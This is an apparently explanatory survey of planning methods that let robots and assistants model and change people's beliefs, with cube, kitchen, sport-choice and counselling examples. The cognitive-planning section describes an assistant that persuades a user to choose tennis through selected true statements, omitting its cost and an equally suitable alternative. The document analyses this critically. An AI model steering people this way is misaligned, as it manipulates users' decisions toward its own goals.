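1. Ana walks to the other table, and the robot picks up the red cube. She cannot see this, so she considers two possibilities: the robot has picked up the cube, or it has done nothing.
2. Ana picks up the white cube while the robot puts the red one in box 1. She now has four possibilities, because the red cube could be in box 1, in box 2, in the robot's hand or still on the table.
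3. Ana comes back and sees that the red cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand. Two possibilities remain, one for each box.
4. Ana can put the white cube in box 2 only if box 2 is empty, which is true in only one of her two remaining worlds. The planner therefore predicts that she will not do it unprompted.
5. If she asks, the robot answers. If she just stands there, the robot tells her that box 2 is empty.

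The first two steps are product updates. The third is *situation assessment*, which deletes every world that Ana can now tell apart from the actual one. The planner searches through both partners' choices and accepts a joint plan only if it has a continuation for every choice Ana might make.

The planner generates the events itself, so the designer doesn't have to write event models for the actions that Ana misses. It uses the task network to find the actions that, as far as Ana knows, the robot could take next, and treats each as something she considers possible. If she is present, she sees which one occurs.

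With the yellow cube back in the task, the robot can inform Ana without speaking. Suppose the red cube is in box 1 and the robot is still holding the yellow one when she returns. The two belong together, so if she watches the robot put the yellow cube in box 1, she can conclude that the red one is there too. The planner can find this solution because it is free to postpone an action until Ana can see it. Waiting isn't always better, though, because the robot gets less done while she is away.

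An earlier planner from the same group would have had the robot speak as soon as Ana returned, because it assumed that she still held her old beliefs and might put the white cube in box 1. The 2024 planner assumes that she has kept track of everything the robot might have done. This is plausible for someone who has agreed to share a task and expects her partner to continue working on it. It is much less plausible for Ana coming home to her pills, since she has no reason to think that anyone has touched them. If the robot assumed that she had doubts about the drawer, it would wait for her to ask, and she wouldn't.

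Shekhar and colleagues ran the planner on nine problems, six with cubes and three in a kitchen like the one above. The number of absent steps is the most actions that the robot can take while the human is away:

| Problem | Absent steps | Most worlds in a state | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cubes, transparent boxes | 2 | 4 | 218 | 9 s |
| 2 cubes, opaque boxes | 2 | 4 | 236 | 14 s |
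| 3 cubes, transparent boxes | 2 | 7 | 1,643 | 10 min |
| 3 cubes, opaque boxes | 2 | 7 | 2,003 | 16 min |
| 3 cubes, transparent boxes | 4 | 14 | 4,107 | 2 h 46 min |
| 3 cubes, opaque boxes | 4 | 14 | 5,607 | 3 h 29 min |
| Cooking | 2 | 3 | 603 | 38 s |
| Cooking | 3 | 4 | 1,054 | 2 min 27 s |
| Cooking | 4 | 5 | 1,800 | 8 min 50 s |

Opaque boxes, which make communication necessary, add between a quarter and two thirds to the planning time. Ana's absence adds far more. If the robot has *m* options at each step and takes *K* steps alone, Ana may have to consider up to *m* to the power of *K* histories. The robot would not have to pause mid-task, because it plans before the task begins. But three and a half hours is a long time to plan for three cubes, and Shekhar and colleagues recommend the method only for short face-to-face tasks. No people took part in these tests. The group's user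 study tested an earlier framework that lacked this kind of reasoning about beliefs.

### Partners who disagree about the task

A human partner may know where everything is and still get in the robot's way because they misunderstand the rules of the task. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* gives the example of preparing a drink. The robot fetches a mug or a glass, and the human gets coffee or orange juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the human may think that any combination will do. Each possible world in the paper's model is a list of constraints on the task, so the worlds differ in which plans they allow.

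If the human doesn't know the rule, the robot can wait to see which drink she takes and then bring the right container. It can also explain the rule, or announce that they are having coffee. If she has already chosen but the robot doesn't know which drink, it can wait or ask. If she has taken the juice and the glass is out of reach, the robot can only explain that the task has failed.

The program, called EPike, decides between these options by repeatedly simulating what may happen over the next three physical actions. A simulation scores 1 if the task succeeds or can still succeed, and 0 if it fails. EPike penalizes talking by multiplying the score by 0.9 for an explanation or a question and by 0.85 for an announcement of intent. An explanation that always works therefore scores 0.9, so the robot gives it if silence scores 0.5 but not if silence scores 0.95. EPike also gives a score of 0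 to any action that would surprise the partner, so the robot explains such an action before taking it.

The tests paired EPike with a second copy of itself, not with a person. The experimenters also paired two copies of a simpler program based on an earlier system, Pike, which assumes that everyone shares its beliefs. They ran each hand-written case 20 times and added random tasks in which the partners disagreed about up to three constraints. Given enough time, EPike succeeded more often than the simpler program on the random tasks, and it failed less often at every time limit. When EPike didn't succeed, it had usually found no good action in time and so did nothing. A copy of EPike is an unusually easy partner because it reasons just as EPike predicts, whereas a person might grab the juice while the robot is still explaining.

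### Warning someone in time

In *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, Bolander and Grosinger ask which of a person's mistaken beliefs a robot should correct, and when, since a robot that corrected all of them would soon be unbearable. In their example, Hanna believes that the sugar dispenser contains sugar, but it contains salt. She also wrongly believes that the car parked behind her house is red. Her mistake about the sugar matters if she is about to have coffee, but her mistake about the car may never matter.

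To decide, the robot has to compare what Hanna thinks will happen with what she will think once it has happened. After a sip she will know that the dispenser contains salt, so the robot can't find her mistake by modelling only her beliefs at that moment. The mistake is in what she expects now. Bolander and Grosinger therefore add an operator for expectation to the logic of plausibility. Hanna *expects* whatever is true in the most plausible of the worlds she can't tell apart in advance. What she will know and believe depends only on the worlds she still can't tell apart afterwards.

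The sip separates the sugar world from the salt world. Once she has sipped, what she knows and believes will depend only on the salt world. What she expects still depends on both worlds, and she ranks the sugar world first, so she expects sugar even though she will then know that it is salt.

The extra operator is needed in general, although for the coffee it would be enough to say that Hanna believes now that the action will lead to sweet coffee. Suppose she tosses a coin that she thinks is biased towards heads. She expects heads because she finds that outcome most plausible. But in the standard logic she doesn't believe that the toss will give heads, because that would require every outcome she considers possible to be heads, and she knows it could be tails.

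A statement is a *relevant announcement* if it meets three conditions:

- Nothing undesirable is the case now.
- Hanna's coming actions will lead to something undesirable, and she expects that they won't.
- If the robot makes the statement first, she will expect the undesirable outcome, and can change her plans.

"The dispenser contains salt" is relevant before Hanna pours. It is still relevant after she has poured, because it saves her from the sip, although the coffee is already ruined. After the sip it is too late. Speaking early is not always better, however, since Hanna may not be going to have coffee at all, or she may be on the phone. A reminder to take her insulin would justify interrupting the call, but the salt can wait until she hangs up.

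In a longer example, Hanna's raincoat falls out of her backpack through a hole she doesn't know about. She may go hiking or stay at home, and the hole matters only if she hikes. The best moment to tell her is when she picks up the backpack, because the robot then knows she is going and she can still mend the hole and fetch the coat. A warning on the mountain would also be relevant, but she would have to travel home before she could act on it.

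If Hanna stays at home to read on her tablet, the battery will run out, which she doesn't expect. The method produces no announcement in this case, because its announcements correct beliefs about present facts, but Hanna is mistaken about how reading will affect the battery.

The robot also needs a list of outcomes that Hanna wants to avoid and the sequence of actions she will take, both of which are hard to obtain. Given these, it can find a relevant announcement, if there is one, in time polynomial in the size of the updated model, though that model may grow very quickly with the number of actions. Bolander and Grosinger have not yet tried the method on a robot but plan to, possibly using a platform on which Dissing and co-authors have already installed a reasoner based on dynamic epistemic logic.

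### Being understood by an observer

People also form beliefs about the robot. A supervisor who can tell what it is trying to do can help it or stop it, and one who can't may misjudge it. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe such an observer by a *belief state*, the set of all states that fit what she has observed so far. Each new observation updates it:

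```
new belief state = every state that
   (1) some action could produce from a state in the old belief state, and
   (2) would have given the observation that she has just received
```

In one example, a robot that manages a port has to load a crate of sensitive cargo and take in new cargo. The supervisor knows what was in the port at the start, but her sensors only tell her that something has been loaded or that cargo has arrived, not which crates were involved. If the robot loads the crate first, she can work out which one it was. If it takes in the new cargo first, she can't tell which of several crates it loaded. Both plans are equally efficient and have the same physical result, so the robot should load first if the goal is for her to know which crate was loaded.

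A plan is *legible* if it helps the observer identify the robot's goal. Sreedharan and colleagues call a plan *j*-legible if the observer's final belief state fits at most *j* of the goals she thought possible. The robot can therefore add this condition to its goal and search much as it would for any other plan.

The port is a lucky case, because legibility costs nothing there. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, measured the usual price. Their method uses a standard planner to generate up to 200 different plans for the robot's goal and then picks one that a simulated observer finds easy to read. The observer assumes that the robot is efficient, so she asks how well the actions she has seen would fit a sensible plan for each possible goal *g*:

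```
R(actions, g) = cost of the cheapest plan for g
                -------------------------------------------------
                cost of the cheapest plan for g with these actions

P(actions | g) is proportional to exp(R / τ)
```

The number τ sets how strongly she penalises detours. Suppose the robot has set off down the hall, which is on the lowest-cost route to the kitchen, so R is 1 for the kitchen. The lowest-cost route to the bedroom has a cost of 8, but going by way of the hall raises this to 16, so R is 0.5 for the bedroom. If τ is 0.25 and she thought both goals equally likely at first, she now gives the kitchen a probability of about 88 per cent.

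The robot has to do this calculation with the observer's map, which may differ from its own. In one example, a rescue robot searches a building while a commander follows its position on a map that doesn't show the obstacles the robot has detected. The robot uses the commander's map to judge how clearly a route shows where it is going, and its own map to judge how much effort the route would take. The most legible route crosses some obstacles, because going round them would take the robot towards other rooms and suggest the wrong destination.

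Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten problems in each of nine standard planning domains, with four possible goals per problem. Without a penalty for length, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the shortest plan and 2.09 times as long. A small penalty reduced these figures to 1.16 and 1.36, and a larger one removed nearly all of the extra legibility and length. Results varied widely between domains. When the observer saw everything and length carried no penalty, plans for delivering packages were three times as legible and three times as long as the shortest plan. Plans for stacking blocks were 2.4 times as legible but more than six times as long, partly because the robot could make its goal clearer by going in loops. In an intrusion-detection domain, legibility did not improve.

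These figures measure legibility as a formula defines it, and Persiani and Hellström leave for future work whether people judge plans the same way. They cite a 2015 study of robot arms by Anca Dragan and colleagues, in which participants had to act on their own guess about the robot's goal. Legible movements made the robot seem easier to interpret, and the interaction went more smoothly and felt more collaborative. This is encouraging, but an arm's path towards an object is much easier to read than a plan with twenty steps.

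### Explaining only what matters

Sometimes the robot's best plan will puzzle the observer, whatever order its actions come in, because she misunderstands how the robot works. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know that it may topple over will wonder why it tucks in its arm.

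*Model reconciliation* treats an explanation as a correction to the user's picture of the robot. The program starts from that picture and changes one item at a time, such as a precondition, an effect or a cost, always to match the real robot. It stops when the robot's plan is also the best plan in the corrected picture. The user of Fetch is wrong about three things:

- Moving requires a tucked arm.
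- Moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The first correction is enough because it shows her that the puzzling step is necessary and that no shorter plan would work. Telling her more could even mislead her. If she also learned that the torso must be lowered, but not that tucking lowers it, she would think the plan lacked a step.

The method assumes that the user can work out the best plan based on her own understanding of the task, and would therefore notice a shorter one. Sreedharan and colleagues admit that people are not perfectly rational, but report that the explanations have proved useful in many situations. Another option is to change the surroundings. In another of their examples, a robot waiter takes a roundabout route because tables block the direct one, and a barrier would make the reason obvious to customers. Their program calculated that the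 barrier wasn't worth adding for a single order but was for ten rounds of service, even assuming that customers would stop being puzzled after a while.

### What the person noticed

All these methods depend on the robot knowing what the human saw. The cube planner assumes that Ana sees an action if she and the robot are at the same table and both focused on it. EPike assumes that everyone observes every action. The port robot knows exactly which observation each of its actions will give the supervisor.

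People miss a surprising amount of what happens in front of them. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked participants to watch a video and count how often the players in white passed a basketball. During the video, someone in a gorilla costume walks through the middle of the group. About half of the participants did not notice the gorilla. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, cite this experiment as a reason to put attention into the logic. In an earlier model, a person paid attention either to everything or to nothing. They add a separate fact for each person and each topic, "Ana is paying attention to whether *p*", and two principles:

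```
Attentiveness:  if Ana is paying attention to p, she learns the truth
                about p, and that she was paying attention to it
Inertia:        if Ana is not paying attention to p,
                she learns nothing about p
```

By these principles, a viewer who is busy counting learns that there were 15 passes but learns nothing about a gorilla. In reality, people often conclude that what they did not notice did not happen. A second version of the model therefore gives each person default beliefs, such as "there is no gorilla", which they adopt about anything they fail to attend to. The viewer then forms a false belief even if she had no opinion beforehand. She may also wrongly believe that she was watching everything, so it would not occur to her to ask.

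In the three-cube example, the robot has waited for Ana so that she can see it put the yellow cube in box 1, but at that moment she is looking at the white cube in her hand. The planner deletes the world in which the red cube is in box 2 and predicts that she will put the white cube in box 2 herself. By the inertia principle, she still considers both boxes possible. She will hesitate or guess, and the robot has no plan for telling her because it counts her as informed. The worst outcome here is a white cube in the wrong box, but Belardinelli and Bolander point to a more serious case, in which a rescue robot wrongly relies on a human teammate having noticed a danger.

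A plan's effect can depend on what the observer misses. Persiani and Hellström tested this by hiding up to 80 per cent of the actions and their details from the simulated observer. In the package domain, legible plans went from being 3.08 times as legible as the most efficient plans to only 1.15 times. In the intrusion domain, the ratio rose slightly, from 1 to 1.16. Even in this test, the robot knew which details the observer would miss.

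The logic of attention lets a designer describe Ana's lapse but gives the robot no way to detect it. A cautious robot could treat her attention as unknown and track both a world in which she noticed the yellow cube and one in which she didn't. It would then tell her about the box whenever not knowing could lead her to make a mistake. But each action she might have missed can double the number of worlds, and the cube planner already needed hours with 14. The robot would also keep telling her about things she had just watched it do. To weigh annoying her against leaving her uninformed, it needs the probability that she missed something. A plausibility ranking can record that she probably saw the cube go in, but it doesn't distinguish a one-in-three chance that she missed it from a one-in-a-hundred chance.

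## Changing intentions by changing beliefs

A robot that shares a task with someone can leave that person's mistakes uncorrected unless they affect the task. But sometimes the task is a decision that only the person can make. Suppose Ana's doctor has told her to exercise regularly and she can't choose a sport. Her assistant succeeds only if she forms an intention, but none of its actions can directly produce one.

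A planning agent can change a person's intentions by changing their beliefs, because people decide partly based on what they believe. Lorini (2024), in *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication*, describes a program whose goal is to get a commuter to stop driving to work. If the commuter cares mainly about money, the program should point out that a car costs much more to use than a bicycle. The same fact would have little effect on someone who cares mainly about health. To choose what to say, the program needs a record of the person's beliefs and desires, and a rule for how the two lead to a decision.

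*A Simple Framework for Cognitive Planning* (Fernandez Davila, Longin and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *cognitive planning* for planning that aims to change another agent's beliefs and, through them, that agent's intentions. Epistemic planning aims only to change beliefs, whereas a cognitive planner chooses which beliefs to change by working out what Ana would then decide.

### A list instead of a set of worlds

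In a model built from possible worlds, Ana believes everything that follows from her beliefs, so a reminder that it is too early for her next pill tells her nothing. Fernandez Davila and colleagues avoid this with a *belief base*, the finite or infinite list of statements that an agent explicitly holds. A state consists of one such list for each agent together with the true facts, and two kinds of belief follow from it:

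```
explicit belief:  Ana explicitly believes α
                  if α is on her list

implicit belief:  the machine implicitly believes α
                  if α is true in every state in which
                  everything on the machine's list is true
```

The second definition still uses possible worlds, but the program derives them from the list, which saves a great deal of space. De Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)*, calculate that a card game in which four players each hold five of 50 cards needs about 5.5 × 10²³ worlds. The lists only need to contain what each player has seen.

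Ana's list may contain all the facts about her last pill without the conclusion that it is too early for another. The machine has the same facts on its own list and implicitly believes the conclusion. By design, the logic gives implicit beliefs only to the machine, because the machine can calculate every consequence of what it knows, while people have limited time and attention. If the machine tells Ana that it is too early, her list gains an entry, so a planner can account for the effect of telling her.

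Giving an agent only explicit beliefs creates the opposite problem, because the agent then draws no conclusions at all. If "tennis is a land sport" and "tennis is expensive" are on Ana's list, she does not believe that tennis is an expensive land sport unless that sentence is there too. The designer has to put back, rule by rule, the inferences that a real person would make, for example that anyone who believes tennis is a land sport also believes it is not a water sport.

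A list also can't record that Ana knows something but isn't thinking of it. *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions*, a forerunner from 1994, looks at a speaker who wants a hearer to accept a proposal and must decide whether to give the reason for it. Giving the reason can help even when the hearer already knows it, if they aren't thinking of it at the time. But adding a statement to a belief base that already lists it changes nothing, so the planner would point out a conclusion Ana has not drawn but would not remind her of an appointment she has momentarily forgotten.

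### Speech as an addition to the machine's list

The planner works entirely from the machine's point of view, which makes its speech act very simple:

```
inform(machine, Ana, α)  =  the machine adds "Ana believes α"
                            to its own list
```

This definition doesn't include Ana's real beliefs. A plan is a sequence of such additions, and it succeeds if the machine ends up believing that its goal holds. Fernandez Davila and colleagues note in a footnote that this assumes the machine believes by default that the hearer trusts its judgment and will believe what it says.

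The full logic is at least as hard as the PSPACE-complete problems, because implicit beliefs about implicit beliefs can nest without limit. The planner uses a restricted language in which only the machine has implicit beliefs and these never nest. Checking whether a formula of this language can be true is NP-complete, and a short translation turns it into a formula of ordinary propositional logic:

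1. The program replaces "Ana explicitly believes α" with a single new letter. This works because a statement is either on her list or not, whatever else the list contains.
2. Only the machine's implicit beliefs still need worlds. Without nesting, the program never has to consider more worlds than the length of the formula.
3. For each letter *q* and each world *z*, the program introduces a variable *q_z*, which means that *q* is true in world *z*. Another variable, *r_z*, means that the machine considers world *z* possible. "The machine implicitly believes *q*" then becomes "if *r_z* then *q_z*", repeated for every *z* and joined by "and".

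The result is only moderately longer than the original, and the program can pass it to a SAT solver, a standard tool that searches for truth values that make a propositional formula true.

Finding a plan is harder than checking a formula, because the plan has to work in every state the machine considers possible. Fernandez Davila and colleagues show that the problem is in the class Σ₂P, one level above NP, and Lorini later describes it as complete for that class. The problem is therefore decidable, unlike planning with possible worlds, and no harder than classical planning. The proof depends on lists only growing. Informing Ana of the same thing twice has the same effect as informing her once, so if any plan exists, there is one that uses each speech act at most once. The program can guess such a plan and use a solver to check it.

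### Choosing a sport

In the example that Fernandez Davila and colleagues work out, the assistant knows eight sports and describes each of them by six features. Five of the sports are enough to show how it reasons:

| Sport | Setting | Place | Company | Cost | Danger | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | land | indoor or outdoor | alone or team | high | medium | medium |
| Soccer | land | indoor or outdoor | team | medium | medium | medium |
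| Squash | land | indoor | alone or team | high | medium | medium |
| Running | land | outdoor | alone | low | medium | high |
| Yoga | land | indoor or outdoor | alone | medium | low | low |

Let the user be Ana. She wants a land sport of medium intensity that is not purely indoor. She has one conditional desire as well: if the sport is expensive, she wants to be able to do it both alone and in a team. Three definitions link these desires to an intention:

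```
ideal(s):      sport s satisfies all of Ana's desires

justified(s):  for each of her desires,
               Ana believes that s satisfies it

potential intention to choose s:
               Ana believes ideal(s), and justified(s) holds
```

The assistant can tell Ana about any feature of any sport, or tell her that a sport is ideal for her. It may not say anything that it doesn't itself believe. It also has to mention how dangerous a sport is before any other feature, and may call a sport ideal only once she has reasons to think so. Its goal is that Ana should have a potential intention to choose some sport, and this plan achieves it:

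1. Tennis is moderately dangerous. (The assistant has to say this first.)
2. Tennis is a land sport.
3. Its intensity is medium.
4. You can play it indoors or outdoors. (From this Ana concludes that it is not purely indoor, by one of the rules that the designer supplied.)
5. You can play it alone or in a team.
6. Tennis is ideal for you.

The plan never mentions that tennis is expensive, because Ana's conditional desire holds as soon as she knows that she can play alone or in a team, whatever the price. The assistant says only true things and follows all its rules, but a person who signs up after this conversation may be unpleasantly surprised by the cost.

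Soccer would have suited Ana just as well. It is a land sport of medium intensity, it is not purely indoor, and since its cost is only medium, the conditional desire doesn't apply. Fernandez Davila and colleagues point out that the planner can put the sports in any order and try them one at a time. That makes the search much faster, but the order determines which sport Ana hears about. If tennis comes before soccer, she gets six reasons to play tennis and never learns that soccer fits her equally well.

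Fernandez, Longin and colleagues (2022) turned the sport scenario into a working program in *An Implemented System for Cognitive Planning*. In *Logic-based cognitive planning for conversational agents*, Fernandez Davila, Longin and colleagues (2024) present a later version in which the assistant builds a model of the user's beliefs and desires during the conversation. They compare a planner that tries out plans with a SAT solver to one that states the whole problem as a single quantified formula, "there is a plan such that in every possible state the goal holds". A solver for such formulas then does the search.

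### A hearer who already disagrees

Suppose Ana thinks that tennis is a purely indoor sport. The assistant tells her that it isn't, and in its model her list of beliefs now contains both statements, because adding a belief never removes another. The contradiction has no further consequences in a list, whereas in the logic of possible worlds it made her believe everything.

But the planner only checks whether the sentences it needs are on the list of beliefs. Because "Tennis is not purely indoor" is there, the planner concludes that she believes her desire is satisfied and proceeds to the recommendation, even though the list still includes the opposite belief. Similarly, after the robot tells Ana that her pills are in the cabinet, her list places them in both the drawer and the cabinet, so the model cannot predict where she will look.

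Fernandez Davila and colleagues acknowledge that their logic covers only the addition of beliefs, and they leave belief revision to future work. Their planner is fast partly because hearers never drop a belief. If a statement could remove an earlier one, repeating a speech act might make a difference, and the argument that limits the length of plans would no longer hold.

Assuming that hearers believe what they are told is probably more damaging in practice. Cohen and Perrault distinguished informing from convincing so that a planner could represent a hearer who has been told something but isn't convinced. Without this distinction, the assistant never predicts that an argument will fail, so it has no reason to prepare a second one.

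### Asking before telling

Most people already think that exercise is good for them, and many would like to do more, so Ana may not need a list of facts about tennis. *Motivational interviewing*, a counselling method from clinical psychology, starts from these existing beliefs and desires. The counsellor asks about the client's desires and values, and helps the client notice where their behaviour conflicts with them.

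*Cognitive Planning in Motivational Interviewing* (Lorini, Sabouret and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that plans such a conversation, whereas earlier automated interviewers followed dialogue trees written by their designers. The program first looks for a plan made up only of statements. If there is none, it looks for questions whose answers would make such a plan possible. A *strong* plan works whatever the person answers, while a *weak* plan works if she answers yes to every question. The program uses weak plans, which are much easier to compute, and replans when an answer makes the current plan fail.

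The goal in their example is that if Ana doesn't exercise regularly, she should be aware that this conflicts with something she wants. The program begins by asking whether she practises a sport regularly, since a yes would settle the matter. She answers no. It then asks whether she wishes to be in good health, whether she spends a lot of time commuting and whether she has an office job. She says yes each time, and the program makes two statements:

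- Because she commutes and works in an office, her lifestyle is sedentary.
- Because her lifestyle is sedentary, she will not be in good health unless she practises a sport regularly.

The order of the statements matters because the program may use a condition in an argument only if it believes that Ana accepts the condition, and she has not described her own life as sedentary. The first statement leads her to conclude that it is, through a rule that lets her infer this from premises she has already agreed to.

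The program can also revise its beliefs about Ana. It divides its beliefs into a core, which includes its general assumptions about health and human reasoning, and a changeable part. If an answer contradicts the core, the program ignores it. Otherwise the program adds the answer and keeps only the changeable beliefs that appear in every largest possible set of such beliefs consistent with the answer. However, it still models the effects of a statement on Ana only as additions to her mental state.

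Lorini and colleagues restore the distinction between informing and convincing, but they make it depend on wording. "I think that α is true" makes the hearer believe that the program believes α, whereas "α is true" makes the hearer believe α. Real listeners do not always believe what they are told. The conversation also ends as soon as the program has made its statements, so the program never asks Ana whether she agrees.

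This dialogue is in some tension with the method it follows. Lorini, Ochs and Sabouret (2024), in *Cognitive Planning for Persuasive Multimodal Interaction*, write that an interviewer should avoid premature advice and use the client's own arguments. The program takes its premises from Ana, but it draws the conclusion for her. In a sample conversation from *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025), the client wants to practise speaking regularly, and the counsellor mostly asks questions or repeats what it has heard. When the client asks for practical ideas, the counsellor restates the request. After more than 30 turns, the client comes up with their own idea, which is to vividly imagine how better speech could change their life.

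A test with older adults suggests that the difference in style matters. *A virtual coach with more or less empathy* (Chauvin, Clavel and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of motivational interviewing, delivered by a non-directive website, a non-directive virtual agent and a directive virtual agent. The non-directive agent tended to strike participants as more empathetic and trustworthy than the directive one, and it significantly raised their confidence that they could overcome obstacles to exercise. The study compares ways of conducting an interview and doesn't estimate what planning adds.

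CoPains, the research project behind this work, measured participants' physical activity with a standard questionnaire, along with their confidence in their own abilities. It did not test its agents outside the laboratory. Lorini, Ochs and Sabouret expect that in everyday use such an agent could raise people's confidence considerably but improve their planning of exercise only a little. If so, the agent can change the belief it targets without producing much intention to exercise.

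They also propose combining the planner with a language model. The language model would translate what the person says into formulas, the planner would choose the next speech act, and the language model would put it into words. Other counselling programs also track the client's state separately from the wording. For instance, *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) presents a counsellor agent that infers the client's state as the conversation goes on.

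### Plans that the other person could accept

*Towards Empathetic Planning* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2019) starts with a goal the person already has, whereas cognitive planning starts with a decision the assistant wants the person to make. In the paper's main example, Alice, who has panic disorder and agoraphobia, needs to get to work. The bus is the fastest way, but she cannot board a crowded one, so she walks. Her assistant knows of a nearly empty bus on a similar route, but Alice either believes it is always crowded or has never heard of it.

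An assistant that assumes Alice sees the world as it does will send her to the crowded bus, because that plan is the quickest. Shvo and McIlraith call this assistant sympathetic. The *empathetic* one looks for the best plan by Alice's standards. Taking the empty bus is better for her than walking, but she won't do it while she thinks the bus is crowded, so the plan has to begin by telling her that it isn't. The change in belief is there only because the plan would fail without it. (The formula printed in the paper has the two beliefs the wrong way round, with the assistant believing that the bus is crowded and Alice believing that it isn't.)

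To reason as Alice would, the assistant uses an operation called *projection*:

```
the assistant's knowledge implies:   Alice believes φ
the projected knowledge contains:    φ
```

The assistant does the same for the preconditions and effects of every action, which produces the planning problem as Alice sees it. The assistant is *selectively task-empathetic* if the best plans for this projected problem are exactly the best plans Alice would find herself. In that case, Shvo and McIlraith argue, the plan it recommends is at least as good for her as any she could have found. This guarantee is hard to use because checking the condition requires knowing Alice's real beliefs and abilities, which the assistant normally can't see. Shvo and McIlraith also assume that the assistant already has an accurate estimate of her preferences, and in their experiments it knows all the facts.

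Forty people read 12 short scenarios about Alice and a virtual assistant, and rated each on a five-point scale. For the nine scenarios with an empathetic assistant, 87 per cent agreed that it had taken Alice's perspective, and 82 per cent would have found it helpful in her place. The average rating for perspective-taking was 4.21 for the empathetic assistant and 1.72 for the sympathetic one. The gap is large, but the sympathetic assistant was a weak comparison, since it recommends a crowded bus when Alice has agoraphobia and a dark, deserted street when she wants to feel safe. The raters were also judging stories about someone else, and were told what Alice feared.

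Empathetic planning leaves less room for manipulation than cognitive planning because the assistant takes its goal from the person. It can also do less for Ana, because if she has no wish to exercise, the assistant has no goal to serve and will never bring up tennis.

### Attitude, norms and control

Ana may believe that tennis is ideal for her and still stay at home because she doubts that she could learn to serve. The sport example doesn't include such doubts. Lorini and colleagues mention them, along with fear of injury, as obstacles that their interviewing program can't yet handle. Icek Ajzen's *theory of planned behaviour*, a well-known theory in psychology, accounts for such doubts by treating an intention as dependent on a person's attitude to an activity, social norms and how able the person feels to do it.

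Brännström, Kampik and Nieves, in *Towards Human-Aware Epistemic Planning For Promoting Behavior-Change* (2020), build this theory into a planner for a virtual school cafeteria, where children with autism can practise situations that they find stressful. Each component is a sum of products:

```
attitude   A = sum of b × e   b: how far he expects an outcome
                              e: how good or bad he finds it
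norms      N = sum of n × m   n: a social influence
                              m: how much he wants to comply
control    C = sum of p × c   p: an aspect of doing the activity
                              c: how well he can control it

intention    = w1 × A + w2 × N + w3 × C
```

The weights w1, w2 and w3 depend on the activity. The paper's example is John, a 13-year-old with social anxiety who is entering the cafeteria with his teacher. Each of his beliefs gets two scores between −3 and +3:

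| John's belief | First score | Second score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| There will be a lot of people (attitude) | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Strangers may look at him (norms) | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| The queue will be complicated (control) | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| His teacher knows what to do (control) | +3 | +3 | +9 |

With equal weights, his intention comes to −1. The paper prints −9, which does not follow from its own figures for the three components. The difference matters to a planner because, if the total is −1, signs that explain the queue could be enough to get him to go in. Lowering his first score for the queue from +3 to +1 would raise the total to +1. The same signs would leave him far from going in if the total were −9.

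The scale causes a further problem. In the formal definitions every score lies between 0 and 1, and Brännström and colleagues suggest converting the scores in the example to that range. No product could then be negative, so each additional unpleasant thing that John expects could raise his calculated intention to enter but never lower it.

The planner uses a coarser description, in which stress related to attitude, norms and control can each be low, medium or high. Turning down the sound relieves attitude stress, dimming the lights relieves norm stress, and adding guides relieves control stress. A child can move from the lobby to the queue only if none of the three is high. If all three are high, the planner adds guides, lowers the sound, dims the lights and then predicts that the child will move on. Getting from the queue to the food requires low control stress, so for that step the planner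 adds guides twice. When several plans would work, the program simulates each one and compares the results using weights for the individual child.

Brännström and colleagues tested the planner in 12 runs with a simulated child. The runs show that the planner follows its rules, but the link between dimmer lights and social pressure remains an assumption. The group did ask autism experts which component to work on first. Brännström's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues (2021), distinguishes 27 mental states by rating attitude, norms and control each as negative, medium or positive. The experts said which change from each state would motivate a person most, and their answers form a map of routes from the worst state to the best.

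This approach doesn't require John to trust the agent, because the agent changes his surroundings rather than telling him things he has to believe. The mental states it models can get worse as well as better, so it avoids the problem of lists that only grow. But it doesn't represent the content of his beliefs, so a planner that tracks only his high stress about control can't distinguish worry about paying from worry about where to put his tray, and the two call for different help.

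### Desires that never change

In the sport example, Ana has one set of desires, and nothing the assistant says can change it. Suppose she wanted a water sport of medium intensity. The only water sports on the list are swimming, which is high intensity, and diving, which is low intensity. The planner would report that there is no plan, but a friend might tell her that swimming is hard at first and that she would come to enjoy it.

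De Lima and colleagues account for the friend's remark by defining desires in terms of beliefs. Ana desires something if her list contains the statement that it leads to a reward or pleasure, and is averse to it if her list contains the statement that it leads to punishment or pain. New information can therefore create a desire. The list can contain both kinds of statement, so the logic can also represent ambivalence, such as wanting to swim for pleasure while dreading the cold. Motivational interviewers spend much of their time on such ambivalence.

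Philosophers have long disputed whether desires are beliefs of this kind. The opposing view, which goes back to David Hume, is that the two are distinct, so a person can be convinced that swimming would do them good and still have no desire to swim. De Lima and colleagues side with the view that desires reduce to beliefs, partly because it keeps the logic simple, but they note the objection that desires and beliefs should be able to change independently.

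The definition also makes the assumption of a trusting hearer matter more. If Ana believes whatever she is told, and a desire is only a belief about what is rewarding, then the assistant can make her want to go diving by telling her she would love it, and it no longer has to find a sport that suits her.

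## Emotions as combinations of appraisals

When Ana is upset to find the drawer empty, the robot has to know why before it can help. If she is afraid of missing her dose, it should tell her where the pills are. If she is angry because someone has been through her things, telling her this may make her angrier, since it reveals who did it. A planner that records only "Ana is upset" will choose the same action in both cases.

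Appraisal theory traces the differences between emotions to the evaluations, or appraisals, behind each one. A planning agent can use these appraisals to identify what it could change about a person's emotional state. To do this, it needs a list of appraisals, a rule for which combinations make up which emotions, and a description of how its own actions affect each appraisal.

### Hope and fear in symbols

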